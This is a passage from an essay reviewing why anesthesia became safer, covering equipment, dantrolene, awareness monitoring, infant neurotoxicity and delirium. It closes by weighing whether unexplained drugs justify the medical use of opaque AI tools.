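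Safety devices can break too, so anesthetists check the machine before using it. The US Food and Drug Administration published a checklist in 1986 and revised it in 1993. Among other steps, the anesthetist makes sure there is a hand-operated bag in case the machine fails, tests the hoses for leaks, and checks that the oxygen analyzer reads 21 percent in room air. These checks can only find faults already present, so anesthetists still need alarms during the operation.

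The connectors and proportioning devices almost certainly saved lives, because they block known errors that deprive a patient of oxygen. How many they saved depends on how often anesthetists used to make these errors, and there is no reliable figure for that.

### Safer drugs

Chloroform was the most dangerous of the early anesthetics, yet ether took a century to replace it fully, according to *A Brief History*. Giving up chloroform surely saved lives, but it explains little of the decline in American anesthesia deaths since the 1950s, because few American anesthetists used it by then.

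Ether and cyclopropane, a gas that anesthetists began using in the 1930s, can explode when mixed with oxygen, and a spark of static electricity is enough to set them off. To prevent explosions, hospitals laid floors that conduct electricity, gave staff special shoes, and restricted electrical devices near the patient. Halothane, which came into use in 1956, does not burn under normal operating room conditions. By about 1980, halothane and its successors had largely replaced the explosive drugs in richer countries. Explosions had always been rare, so ending them saved few lives directly. The indirect benefit may have been larger, because hospitals could now use electronic monitors more freely.

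Within a few years of halothane's introduction, doctors were reporting patients who survived surgery and then died of liver failure. The National Halothane Study, a large review of American hospital records in the 1960s, compared deaths after different anesthetics and looked for massive liver damage in patients who had died. Such damage was rare after any anesthetic, and the overall death rate after halothane was no higher than after the alternatives. But a few unexplained cases suggested that halothane could occasionally destroy the liver, especially in patients who had received it more than once.

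The study's comparison of death rates could mislead because anesthetists chose the drug for each patient. For example, they often gave cyclopropane to patients already in shock, which would make the drug look more dangerous than it was. Later research linked the liver injury to an immune reaction against proteins altered by halothane's breakdown products. The body breaks down isoflurane and desflurane much less, and these drugs very rarely cause the injury.

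Newer drugs are also easier to adjust. An inhaled anesthetic that dissolves readily in blood takes effect and wears off slowly, because the blood absorbs much of it before the concentration in the lungs and brain can rise. The table gives approximate solubilities, measured as the concentration in blood divided by the concentration in lung gas once both have stopped changing.

| Anesthetic | Came into use | Solubility in blood | Explosive |
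|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | 1840s | 12 | Yes |
| Cyclopropane | 1930s | 0.5 | Yes |
| Halothane | 1956 | 2.4 | No |
| Isoflurane | About 1980 | 1.4 | No |
| Desflurane | 1990s | 0.4 | No |

With desflurane, an anesthetist can correct an overdose faster, and the patient spends less time in the dangerous stage between unconsciousness and waking. This could well prevent some deaths, but it can't explain the main fall in deaths, which came before desflurane was available. Propofol, a short-acting injected drug, arrived only in the 1980s. Cyclopropane, which was in use in the 1930s, is nearly as insoluble as desflurane, yet anesthesia was far more dangerous then than it is now.

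### Malignant hyperthermia

Dantrolene, the treatment for malignant hyperthermia, is the clearest case of a new drug preventing anesthetic deaths. In people with this inherited condition, inhaled anesthetics or the muscle relaxant succinylcholine can make the muscles release calcium uncontrollably from their internal stores. Calcium makes muscle contract and burn energy, so the patient usually becomes rigid and produces large amounts of heat, acid and carbon dioxide. Potassium leaking from the damaged muscle can then stop the heart.

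Britt and Kalow (1970), in *Malignant Hyperthermia*, reviewed 89 patients, of whom 57 (64 percent) had died. The anesthetist often had no warning, and 21 of the patients had previously had anesthetics without apparent trouble. Recognizing the reaction early helped a great deal. In six cases the anesthetist stopped the anesthetic within three or four minutes of starting it, the patient's temperature stayed below 39.4°C, and the patient survived.

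The review also reported that anesthetists had given 12 of the patients drugs like curare, which paralyze muscles by blocking signals from the nerves. These drugs never relieved the rigidity, which was a clue to treatment because it suggested that the fault was in the muscle itself.

Dantrolene relaxes muscle by acting inside it. Chemists first made it in 1967 as a muscle relaxant, according to *Development of Ryanodine Receptor (RyR) Inhibitors for Skeletal Muscle and Heart Diseases*, and doctors used it for patients with chronically stiff muscles. In 1975 the South African anesthesiologist Gaisford Harrison used halothane to trigger malignant hyperthermia in susceptible pigs, then treated them with dantrolene, and most survived. The United States approved the drug for malignant hyperthermia in 1979, according to *Systematic analysis of adverse reactions associated with dantrolene treatment*.

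*Dantrolene in human malignant hyperthermia* (1982) reports a study in which anesthesiologists at 65 institutions took part. All 11 patients with definite or probable malignant hyperthermia recovered. The study had no untreated group, but if 64 percent of such patients normally died, the probability that all 11 would survive by luck is

0.36¹¹ ≈ 0.00001.

Better care might already have lowered the death rate without the drug. But even if the rate had fallen to 30 percent, the probability that all 11 patients would survive without the drug would be 0.7¹¹, or about 2 percent.

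Doctors were using dantrolene successfully against malignant hyperthermia before anyone knew exactly how it worked. In *Dantrolene* (1984), Britt, Scott and colleagues were still testing the drug on samples of human muscle to learn more about its action. In 1990 geneticists traced the condition in several families to a region of chromosome 19 that contains the RYR1 gene, and the next year researchers identified a mutation in that gene in susceptible pigs. RYR1 carries the instructions for the ryanodine receptor, a channel that releases calcium stored in muscle cells. Researchers later linked some cases to other genes.

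Researchers still disagreed in November 2025 about exactly where dantrolene binds to the receptor. Hadiatullah, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Crystal structures of Ryanodine Receptor reveal dantrolene and azumolene interactions guiding inhibitor*, found it deep in a cleft in the receptor, next to a molecule closely resembling ATP, which cells use for energy. Another team, using an electron microscope, had placed dantrolene where the crystals showed the ATP-like molecule. Hadiatullah and colleagues suspect that the other team mistook ATP for the drug, since its sample contained both. But their own crystals came from a closely related receptor, because they could not get usable crystals of the human muscle version with dantrolene.

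Dantrolene therefore saved patients well before researchers identified the gene or the binding site. Harrison had good reason to test it, because researchers knew by 1975 that the fault was in the muscle and that dantrolene acted there. It helped to know partly how the injury happened, but he did not need to know how halothane causes unconsciousness.

### How many lives did dantrolene save?

Toyota, Kondo and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Dantrolene Administration with Body Temperature Monitoring Is Associated with Decreased Mortality*, examined 128 Japanese cases from 1995 to 2020. Of the 115 patients given dantrolene, 9.6 percent died, compared with 30.8 percent (4 of 13) of those not given it. This comparison could understate the drug's benefit if doctors withheld it from patients who were recovering anyway, or overstate it if some patients died before doctors could give it. Speed also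 seems to matter. In cases with recorded times, the typical delay between the first sign and the drug was 45 minutes for survivors and 100 minutes for those who died.

Patients also appear to have become more likely to survive without dantrolene. *Malignant hyperthermia when dantrolene is not readily available* (Gong, 2021) covers 92 published cases from China, where few hospitals stock the drug. Among patients who did not receive it, 33 of 59 (56 percent) died between 1985 and 2010, and 9 of 25 (36 percent) died after 2010. With so few patients, the drop could be due to chance. All eight patients who received dantrolene survived.

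These figures show how hard it is to divide the credit for an improvement. Suppose that better monitoring and general care lowered the death rate from 64 to 36 percent, and dantrolene then lowered it to 10 percent. The two contributed about equally in percentage points, at 28 and 26. But dantrolene did much more in relative terms, because it cut the remaining risk by a factor of 3.6, while better care cut the original risk by a factor of 1.8. Both methods are valid, and both rely on figures from different countries and periods.

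An antidote also doesn't guarantee that the death rate will stay low. A North American registry recorded 4 deaths in 291 cases from 1987 to 2006, then 8 in 84 from 2007 to 2012, although dantrolene was available throughout.

Malignant hyperthermia is too rare to explain much of the fall in anesthetic deaths. Toyota and colleagues put its rate at one or two cases per 100,000 anesthetics. If 64 percent of those patients died, that would be 6 to 13 deaths per million. The rate of deaths due only to anesthesia has fallen by 323 per million since before the 1970s, so eliminating these deaths would account for 2 to 4 percent of the fall. Britt and Kalow estimated a rate of one case in 14,000 at a children's hospital in Toronto, which would raise the share to about 14 percent.

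### Specialists, simulators and recovery rooms

In the 1940s, many people who gave anesthetics had little formal training in anesthesia. Specialist training expanded after the Second World War. Gaba argues that the field attracted more capable doctors as it became more technical and grew to include intensive care, and that it also attracted people with engineering backgrounds, who borrowed ideas from aviation. Better training may well have reduced fatal mistakes, but this is hard to test because specialists often take the sickest patients, which can make their death rates look worse than those of less qualified colleagues.

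Simulators let anesthetists practice for emergencies they might otherwise face once in a career. Instructors can give every trainee the same crisis and can let a mistake run its course without harming a patient. Engineers and doctors built a computer-controlled mannequin in the 1960s, and Gaba helped develop a realistic simulated operating room in the late 1980s. He later licensed simulator technology to a manufacturer, which gave him a financial interest. But he wrote in 2000 that only a tiny minority of anesthetists had access to advanced simulation training, so it cannot have contributed much to the fall in deaths before then.

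New airway devices also came mostly after the main decline. A flexible fiberoptic scope lets the anesthetist see while guiding a breathing tube through an unusually shaped throat into the windpipe. The laryngeal mask, which came into general use in the late 1980s, sits over the entrance to the windpipe. It can often deliver oxygen when the anesthetist can't get a tube in, and has very probably saved some patients' lives this way.

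Recovery rooms fit the timing better. Before they became common in the 1940s and 1950s, patients often went back to an ordinary ward half-conscious, where a nurse with many other patients might not notice a blocked airway. In a recovery room, nurses watch each patient until the danger has passed. Intensive care units, which spread from the 1950s, could keep patients on a ventilator for days and probably prevented many deaths from surgery and disease as well as from anesthesia.

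### Dividing the credit

The table sets these changes beside the monitoring standards. The dates are approximate and apply to richer countries.

| Change | When it spread | Evidence that it reduced anesthetic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist training, recovery rooms | 1940s–60s | Plausible and well timed, but untested |
| Indexed gas connectors | From the early 1950s | Strong for wrong-gas deaths; number unknown |
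| Nonexplosive anesthetics | 1956 to about 1980 | Strong for explosions, which were rare |
| Intensive care | 1950s–70s | Plausible; hard to separate from better surgical care |
| Oxygen proportioning, disconnection alarms | 1970s–80s | Strong for the errors they address; number unknown |
| Dantrolene | From 1979 | Good, but for a rare condition |
| Harvard and ASA monitoring standards | 1985–86 | Suggestive; too few accidents to be sure |
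| Standard machine check | From 1986 | Plausible |
| Propofol, desflurane | From the mid-1980s | Conjecture |
| Laryngeal mask | From the late 1980s | Good reason to think it rescues some patients; number unknown |
| Realistic simulators | From the late 1980s, still rare in 2000 | Conjecture |

Researchers can't easily separate the effects of changes such as the new connectors and the recovery rooms, because a hospital that could afford one improvement usually made several, and each took years to spread. Surgery was also improving, and doctors were operating on sicker patients.

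The changes also depended on one another. A monitor is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the reading, and electronic monitors were harder to use around explosive gases. Other safeguards overlap. Suppose ten patients would die because someone connected the wrong cylinder, and either indexed pins or an oxygen analyzer would save them all. In a statistical comparison, whichever safeguard the hospital installed first would appear to save all ten, and the other would appear useless.

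*A Brief History* jointly credits drugs, equipment, techniques, infrastructure, training and the higher status of anesthetists. It also describes long-running studies in Australia and South Africa, begun in the 1960s, that found deaths among fit patients had fallen from 1 in 10,000 anesthetics to 1 in 20,000. Such studies can show that anesthesia became safer in the places they cover, but Gaba still considered the reasons open to debate in 2000. The early dates make trained specialists, recovery rooms and safer machines likelier explanations than anything introduced after 1985, but timing cannot show how much each contributed.

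## Which harms remain where the mechanism is unknown?

The practices that made anesthesia less deadly mostly addressed injuries that someone in the operating room could see or measure within minutes. Doctors have had more trouble reducing, or even counting, cases of waking during surgery, delirium afterwards, and possible damage to developing brains.

### Awake and unable to move

A few patients can later describe parts of their operation. In B-Aware, a trial published in 2004, a 67-year-old woman remembered voices during heart surgery and the pain of people "trying to tear my chest apart." During her lung transplant, another woman heard the staff discussing the war in Afghanistan and disagreed with them, but could not speak.

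No instrument measures consciousness directly, because researchers don't know which brain activity it would have to detect. Anesthetists have to rely on behavior. Without a muscle relaxant, a lightly anesthetized patient often grimaces or jerks a limb, and the anesthetist gives more anesthetic. A relaxant stops these movements and nearly all other behavior without making the patient any less conscious. A racing heart or rising blood pressure can be a clue, but many aware patients show neither.

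The largest study of accidental awareness during general anesthesia is NAP5, an audit of British and Irish hospitals. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, reports its rates as about 1 in 8,000 anesthetics with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without, a 17-fold difference. Some of the gap may arise because relaxants are more common in major surgery. *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask* also found 4.6 times the odds of awareness with relaxants, though the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 18. In NAP5, only patients who had received relaxants suffered psychological trauma. They found the paralysis more distressing than any pain, which they at least recognized, and some later developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

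### Why the rates differ a thousandfold

Estimates of how often awareness happens depend mainly on how researchers look for it:

| Method | What it counts | Cases per million anesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports (NAP5) | Patients who remember and tell someone | About 51 |
| Structured interviews | Patients who remember when asked | About 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Isolated forearm, all adults | Patients who respond to a command just after intubation | About 46,000 |
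| Isolated forearm, ages 18 to 40 | The same | About 110,000 |

NAP5 relied on patients to come forward. Some never do, perhaps because they think the experience was normal or don't know whom to tell. In a structured interview, a researcher asks every patient what they last remember before going to sleep, what they first remember on waking, and whether they remember anything in between. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, a 2025 review, reports that studies using such interviews consistently find at least one case of awareness per 1,000 patients, about 20 times NAP5's overall rate.

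Whether patients report awareness can also depend on when they are interviewed. B-Aware interviewed patients up to three times. A man who had part of his esophagus removed reported nothing at the first two interviews, but at 30 days he remembered voices and being unable to move. Another man reported hearing the saw that opened his breastbone, then denied any memory at both later interviews. Questioning may also lead some patients to mistake a dream, or a memory of waking in the recovery room, for awareness during surgery.

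The methods may agree better for cesarean sections. NAP5 found about 1 case in 670. *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section* found five among 1,161 patients at five centers in Bosnia and Herzegovina, or 1 in 232. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 100, which just includes NAP5's figure.

The isolated forearm technique detects consciousness that patients may not remember. The anesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before injecting the muscle relaxant, so the drug doesn't reach the hand, and then asks the patient to squeeze. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 of 260 patients squeezed, and five of them squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything. In a later study of young adults, 11 percent responded and about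 half of those indicated pain, but again none remembered it, according to Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*.

The responders seem to have understood the words. In the study of young adults, 13 patients responded to a command but not to a nonsense statement, while only four did the reverse. But Pandit doubts the responders were awake in the ordinary sense, because patients in forearm studies rarely move the free hand unless someone tells them to, even while the surgeon is cutting. He also cites two studies in which none of 300 unparalyzed patients responded to commands under similarly light anesthesia.

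Pandit proposes that paralysis itself arouses the brain. When the brain sends a command to move, it predicts the resulting sensations. If they don't arrive, the mismatch rouses the cortex. If he is right, the relaxant used in the forearm test helps produce the state the test detects, so the 4.6 percent rate would not apply to patients who receive no relaxant. The theory is speculative, but it would also explain why aware patients find complete paralysis so terrifying.

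Each of the three methods could therefore be roughly accurate for what it counts. Whether pain that a patient forgets is a serious harm is as much an ethical question as a medical one, but most people would presumably want to avoid such pain.

### A brain monitor and a gas alarm

The bispectral index (BIS) is a number that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity, recorded by a sensor on the forehead. It runs from 0 for a deeply anesthetized patient to 100 for a fully awake one, and the usual target during surgery is 40 to 60. Four large trials tested whether using BIS prevents awareness. The first three enrolled only patients at high risk of it.

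| Trial | Comparison group | Definite awareness with BIS | Definite awareness in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware, 2004 | Usual care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 |
| B-Unaware, 2008 | Exhaled gas kept in a target range | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL, 2011 | Alarm on exhaled gas | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |
| Michigan, 2012 | Alarm on low gas concentration | 8 of 9,460 | 11 of 9,376 |

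In B-Aware, anesthetists in the comparison group relied on clinical signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. BIS reduced awareness by 82 percent. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 2.2 percent, but one more case in the BIS group would have raised it to nearly 6 percent. B-Aware also found no benefit when possible cases of awareness were added to the confirmed ones.

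*Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* (2008) reports the B-Unaware trial, which instead compared BIS monitoring with keeping the anesthetic in the patient's exhaled breath between 0.7 and 1.3 MAC. Each group had two cases of awareness. Scott Kelley, medical director of the company that made the monitor, objected in Citeline's *Anesthesia awareness* that the comparison group had not received standard care. He had a point, since similar results from two precautions don't show that either is useless. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate advantage for one of them.

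The BAG-RECALL trial, reported in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population* (Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2011), therefore repeated the comparison between BIS and gas monitoring with about three times as many patients. This time an alarm sounded when the BIS left its range in one group, or when the gas concentration did in the other. The gas group had fewer cases of awareness, though the difference could be due to chance. *Prevention of Intraoperative Awareness with Explicit Recall in an Unselected Surgical Population* (Mashour, Shanks and colleagues, 2012) tested alerts on ordinary surgical patients in Michigan. That trial stopped early because it had become unlikely to show a clear difference.

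Together, the last three trials found 17 cases of awareness among 13,288 patients with BIS and 15 among 13,202 with gas monitoring, or about 1.3 and 1.1 per 1,000. Measuring the breath does as well as measuring the brain partly because awareness often happens when the patient isn't getting enough of the drug, for example because someone interrupted the gas while moving the patient into the operating room. In three of B-Unaware's four definite cases, the gas had fallen below 0.7 MAC. A gas alarm detects this directly, whereas the BIS can take up to a minute to respond when a patient becomes aroused, according to WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness*.

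The BIS can also be low when a person is awake. Pandit describes volunteers who received a muscle relaxant but no anesthetic. They were fully awake, yet their BIS fell as low as 44, well inside the range for surgery, probably because some of the fast electrical activity the sensor picks up comes from forehead muscles. In B-Unaware, the BIS had risen above 60 in only one of the four definite cases of awareness.

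The gas alarm can also miss awareness. It measures how much of the drug the patient is getting, so the anesthetist has to assume that the patient reacts to it much as others do. One patient in the B-Unaware trial was aware even though the gas never fell below the target range. The alarm also can't be used when the anesthetic is entirely intravenous, because there is no gas to measure.

Only B-Aware randomly assigned patients to BIS or ordinary care, and none of the four trials randomly assigned patients to a gas alarm or ordinary care. *Bispectral index for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery in adults* (2019), a Cochrane review, estimated that BIS reduces awareness from nine to three cases per 1,000 compared with clinical signs, but rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Small trials can add little to this evidence. For example, none of the 200 patients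 in *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* (Kumar, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) was aware, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 15 per 1,000. Patients monitored with BIS in that trial received about a quarter less anesthetic and recovered sooner, which may be a better reason to use the monitor.

### Infants' brains

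Experiments on newborn rodents suggest that inhaled anesthetics can disrupt the connections between nerve cells and kill some of the cells. *Sedative medications*, a July 2026 review, warns against applying these findings directly to children. Many experiments used more than 3 MAC of anesthetic, far above normal doses, and a rodent's brain develops on a different schedule from a child's.

In December 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that repeated anesthetics, or a single one lasting more than three hours, might affect children's brain development when given to children under three or to women in the last three months of pregnancy. Simply comparing children who have had surgery with those who haven't can't show whether anesthetics cause harm, because the illness that made surgery necessary may also affect development.

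The GAS trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 700 infants who needed hernia surgery to general anesthesia or to a regional anesthetic that left them awake. The general anesthetics typically lasted just under an hour. At age five, the average IQ was about 99 in both groups. This is good evidence that one short anesthetic does little or no harm, but the trial didn't test the long and repeated exposures in the warning.

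Trials of longer anesthesia can't usually leave the comparison group awake, so researchers have tested whether a lower dose is better. Ji and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 400 children under two to either the usual sevoflurane or less sevoflurane with two other drugs, for about 70 minutes on average. Epocrates' *Balanced anesthesia reduces exposure but not neurodevelopmental risk* gives the results for the 343 children assessed at about two and a half years old. The lower-dose group breathed about 30 percent less sevoflurane and had an average IQ of 102.5, compared with 103.6 in the usual-dose group. The confidence interval suggests that the lower dose raised IQ by at most 1.7 points, if at all. Both groups received sevoflurane, so the trial can't show whether the drug itself is harmless. Its main result, IQ at age five, is still to come.

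The TREX trial is studying children having operations expected to last at least two hours. Its registry entry, Murdoch Childrens Research Institute's *Neurodevelopmental Outcome After Standard Dose Sevoflurane Versus Low-dose Sevoflurane/Dexmedetomidine/Remifentanil Anaesthesia*, gives a start date of August 2017 and a target of 450 children. The registry still listed the trial as active in May 2026.

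Small effects on IQ are hard to detect because children's scores vary so much. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, the number of children needed in each group to detect a difference of *d* points is about

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / *d*² ≈ 3,500 / *d*².

Detecting a 5-point difference requires about 140 children per group, and detecting a 1-point difference requires about 3,500. With 225 children per group, TREX would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 4 points or more. It could easily miss a smaller effect, although even a 1-point loss could matter because so many children have anesthesia.

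### Delirium after surgery

Delirium is sudden confusion in which patients can't focus and may not know where they are. It usually appears within a few days of surgery, mostly in older people. Many doctors suspected that too much anesthetic contributes to it, because delirium is more common in patients whose EEG showed burst suppression, a pattern in which bursts of activity alternate with near silence. But a frail brain might be more prone to both burst suppression and delirium.

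ENGAGES, an American trial published in 2019, tested this suspicion in more than 1,200 patients aged 60 or over. In one group, anesthetists watched the EEG and reduced the dose to avoid suppression. These patients received less anesthetic and spent less time in suppression, but 26 percent became delirious, compared with 23 percent of those who had usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance. A Canadian trial of the same approach in heart surgery, published in 2024, found no benefit either.

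The question is still open, because other trials compared larger differences in depth. In part of the Balanced Anaesthesia trial, 19 percent of patients became delirious when anesthetists aimed for a BIS of 50, compared with 28 percent when they aimed for 35. But *Is the bispectral index monitoring protective against postoperative cognitive decline?* (Bocskai, Kovács and colleagues, 2020) had pooled earlier trials and found similar rates of delirium one day after surgery with low and high BIS. Perhaps very deep anesthesia does some harm, but most patients aren't anesthetized deeply enough for a small reduction to help. The surgery, the inflammation it causes and the patient's existing illness may matter more than the anesthetic.

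Choosing a different type of anesthetic may not help much. In October 2026, British researchers reported on the VITAL trial, which compared intravenous with inhaled anesthesia for major surgery in over 2,500 patients at almost 50 hospitals. *Warwick leads medical trial investigating impact of anaesthetic choice* (Brooks, 2026) reports "no meaningful difference" in how the patients recovered. That finding covers recovery in general, so the drugs could still differ in how often they cause delirium.

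### Was progress slower where harm was hard to measure?

Anesthesia may have improved fastest where harm was immediate and measurable. A patient without oxygen gets worse within minutes, an instrument can detect the problem, and the anesthetist can see whether the remedy works. An anesthetist who slightly harmed an infant's brain would probably never find out, because any effect would appear years later and nobody can know what the child's IQ would have been without the anesthetic.

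Awareness in emergency departments gives this idea some support. *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder*, the plan for a trial in five departments, estimates that 3.3 to 7.4 percent of surviving patients who were on a ventilator and received a muscle relaxant remember being paralyzed. The rate in operating rooms, where researchers have studied the problem for decades, is 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But emergency patients are sicker, and doctors have less time to adjust the drugs, so the difference is not all due to neglect by researchers. The trial will test whether making a shorter-acting relaxant the default makes such awareness less common.

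The remaining harms are more common than some that doctors have reduced, so rarity doesn't explain why they remain. Researchers who interview patients find about 1,000 cases of remembered awareness per million anesthetics, whereas Bainbridge and colleagues put deaths due only to anesthesia at 34 per million. Delirium affects roughly a quarter of the older patients in trials like ENGAGES. Doctors have greatly improved survival from malignant hyperthermia, even though it affects only one or two patients in 100,000.

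A better explanation is that these harms are harder to study, but this overlaps with the original idea. Infant neurotoxicity is hard to study largely because any harm would appear late and be difficult to distinguish from normal variation.

Delirium fits the hypothesis least well. It is common and appears within days, and staff can detect it with a short bedside test, yet monitoring the depth of anesthesia has not reliably prevented it. Doctors can measure delirium but don't know which cause to remove, whereas they can detect a disconnected hose and know to reconnect it. Measurement therefore seems to help most when it also leads to a remedy. This judgment rests on a handful of cases and may be biased by hindsight, because the harms that remain are bound to look harder than those already solved.

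### Would knowing the mechanism have helped?

Knowing how anesthetics cause unconsciousness would probably help most with preventing awareness during anesthesia. If researchers knew which change in the brain is sufficient for unconsciousness, engineers could build a monitor to detect it and test the monitor without relying on what patients remember. Anesthetists could then identify the unusual patient who is conscious at a normal dose. But NAP5 found that two-thirds of awareness cases arose while patients were going under or waking up, often because of ordinary problems such as a gap in anesthetic delivery or a muscle relaxant that had not worn off. Anesthetists can prevent many of these cases with existing tools.

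For infants, it would be more useful to know how the drugs injure nerve cells, if they do so in children at all. *Sedative medications* notes that the receptor effects that produce anesthesia may also be involved in the damage seen in animals. If the same effects caused both, chemists would have little hope of separating the anesthesia from the damage, and doctors would have to rely on shortening or postponing surgery. If the effects were different, a safer drug might be possible. In either case, only long studies of children can measure how many IQ points a child loses, if any. For delirium, researchers first need to establish how much of it the anesthetic causes.

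## Does the use of unexplained drugs justify the use of unexplained AI?

Doctors began using anesthetics without knowing how they work. Several writers have defended unexplained AI by pointing out that medicine accepts unexplained treatments, though their examples are mostly drugs such as aspirin and lithium rather than anesthetics. The comparison is a good reason not to reject an AI system merely because it is opaque, but it doesn't show that any particular system is safe.

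### Aspirin and lithium

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of the argument, writing about AI tools that help doctors diagnose illness or predict how a patient will fare. Critics had objected that doctors should not rely on a tool that can't justify its answers. London replied that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that the reason lithium stabilizes mood "remains uncertain." Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley quote the passage in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*.

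London thought people expect explanations because fields such as structural engineering can supply them. An engineer can calculate from known properties of steel why a bridge will stand. Medicine understands the body much less well, so a good trial is often better evidence that a treatment works than a theory of why it should. For example, surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false.

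London therefore wanted developers to prove that an AI tool is accurate at a specific task, and regulators to limit its use to that task. If doctors choose a less accurate tool because they can understand how it reaches its answers, some patients may get the wrong diagnosis. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for these errors.

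*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but it calls the argument from unexplained drugs the best objection to that position. Sparrow and Hatherley suggest that patients are owed reasons, and that a process nobody can follow or evaluate may not provide any. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she chose it, whereas an opaque tool may hide the reasons for the choice itself. This objection concerns respect for patients more than their safety.

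A more damaging reply is that trials may reveal less about AI tools than about drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that a model can perform much worse at another hospital in the same city because the data there are different. London's standard could still work, but hospitals would have to keep testing the tool as conditions change.

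Published work seems to make little use of anesthesia in arguments about AI. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* uses paracetamol and MRI scanners as its examples, even though it is about intensive care. Anesthesiologists have written about AI, but *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Safety, and Achieving the Quintuple Aim in Anesthesiology* (Tan and Cannesson, 2023), for example, discusses it as a tool for their own work.

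Someone who takes an aspirin at home relies mainly on what doctors already know about the drug. An anesthetized patient also relies on a person in the room who can notice trouble and change the dose. Aspirin is therefore a precedent for testing an AI system before use, while anesthesia is a precedent for both testing it beforehand and supervising it during use.

### Is testing enough?

In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) argued that people can accept treatments nobody fully understands because regulators require extensive tests, which would very likely expose any hidden dangers. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses, and pharmacologists still have only hypotheses about how some antidepressants work. Scherer wanted equally rigorous testing of AI systems that can't show their reasoning, but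 he doubted that an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration could do it. He expected courts, rather than an agency, to demand more testing, and warned that the cost would favor the largest companies.

The early history of anesthesia doesn't fit this account. Chloroform was in general use before doctors had worked out how to give it safely. Doctors accepted anesthetics because the alternative was surgery on a conscious patient, and they learned about many of the dangers afterwards.

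Modern trials can also miss rare dangers. Malignant hyperthermia occurs in one or two of every 100,000 anesthetics. If researchers tested a new gas that triggers it on 3,000 patients, the probability of seeing even one case at the lower rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

At the higher rate it would be about 6 percent. Doctors had used halothane for several years before they began reporting the liver failures. Testing can rule out common harms, but doctors also need a way to collect reports once the drug is in use to detect rare ones. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that fails once in 100,000 uses, if each use is an independent trial.

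### When the less accurate tool helps more

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning opaque AI altogether, but they deny that the most accurate tool is always best for patients. A diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it, and people often reject an algorithm they don't understand, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

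A made-up example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 80 percent of cases. An opaque tool is right in 95 percent, but doctors follow it only half the time. An interpretable tool is right in 90 percent, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten. If their willingness to follow a tool doesn't depend on whether it is right in that case, the share of correct decisions is

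- with the opaque tool, 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5 percent;
- with the interpretable tool, 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 percent.

So the less accurate tool can lead to better decisions, but how often it does is an empirical question. Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better with an interpretable tool than with a more accurate opaque one. They note that, as of 2022, there was little evidence that even very accurate tools had improved patients' health.

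Explanations can also make doctors too trusting. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that doctors seem to get worse at catching a model's major errors when the model emphasizes its explanations. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) worries that AI will often have the last word because people tend to assume the computer knows best, though he presents this as a warning, not an empirical finding. In the example above, doctors who always followed the interpretable tool would be right in 90 percent of cases but would repeat all its mistakes.

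An interpretable model may not always be less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simpler models are often as accurate as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical records often do. In a rough parallel, trials of awareness under anesthesia found that an alarm based on exhaled gas did about as well as an index calculated from the brain's electrical activity.

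Anesthesia also supports the more general claim that accuracy is not enough, and it shows that being understandable is not enough either. The capnograph, which is easy to interpret, was working throughout Glenda Logsdail's emergency, but nobody acted on it.

### Prediction or research strategy?

In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) ask what kind of analogy London was drawing. In a predictive analogy, we infer that two things with some properties in common also share another. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in several ways. The strength of this inference depends on how the known similarities are connected to life.

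A generative analogy suggests a way to investigate something. After James Watson and Francis Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a codebreaking problem, that of translating a four-letter alphabet into a twenty-letter one. The comparison gave biologists new methods that proved fruitful. Such an analogy can also fail. Lord Kelvin's attempt to treat atoms as vortices led nowhere, probably because vortex theory gave physicists no way to investigate what was inside the atom.

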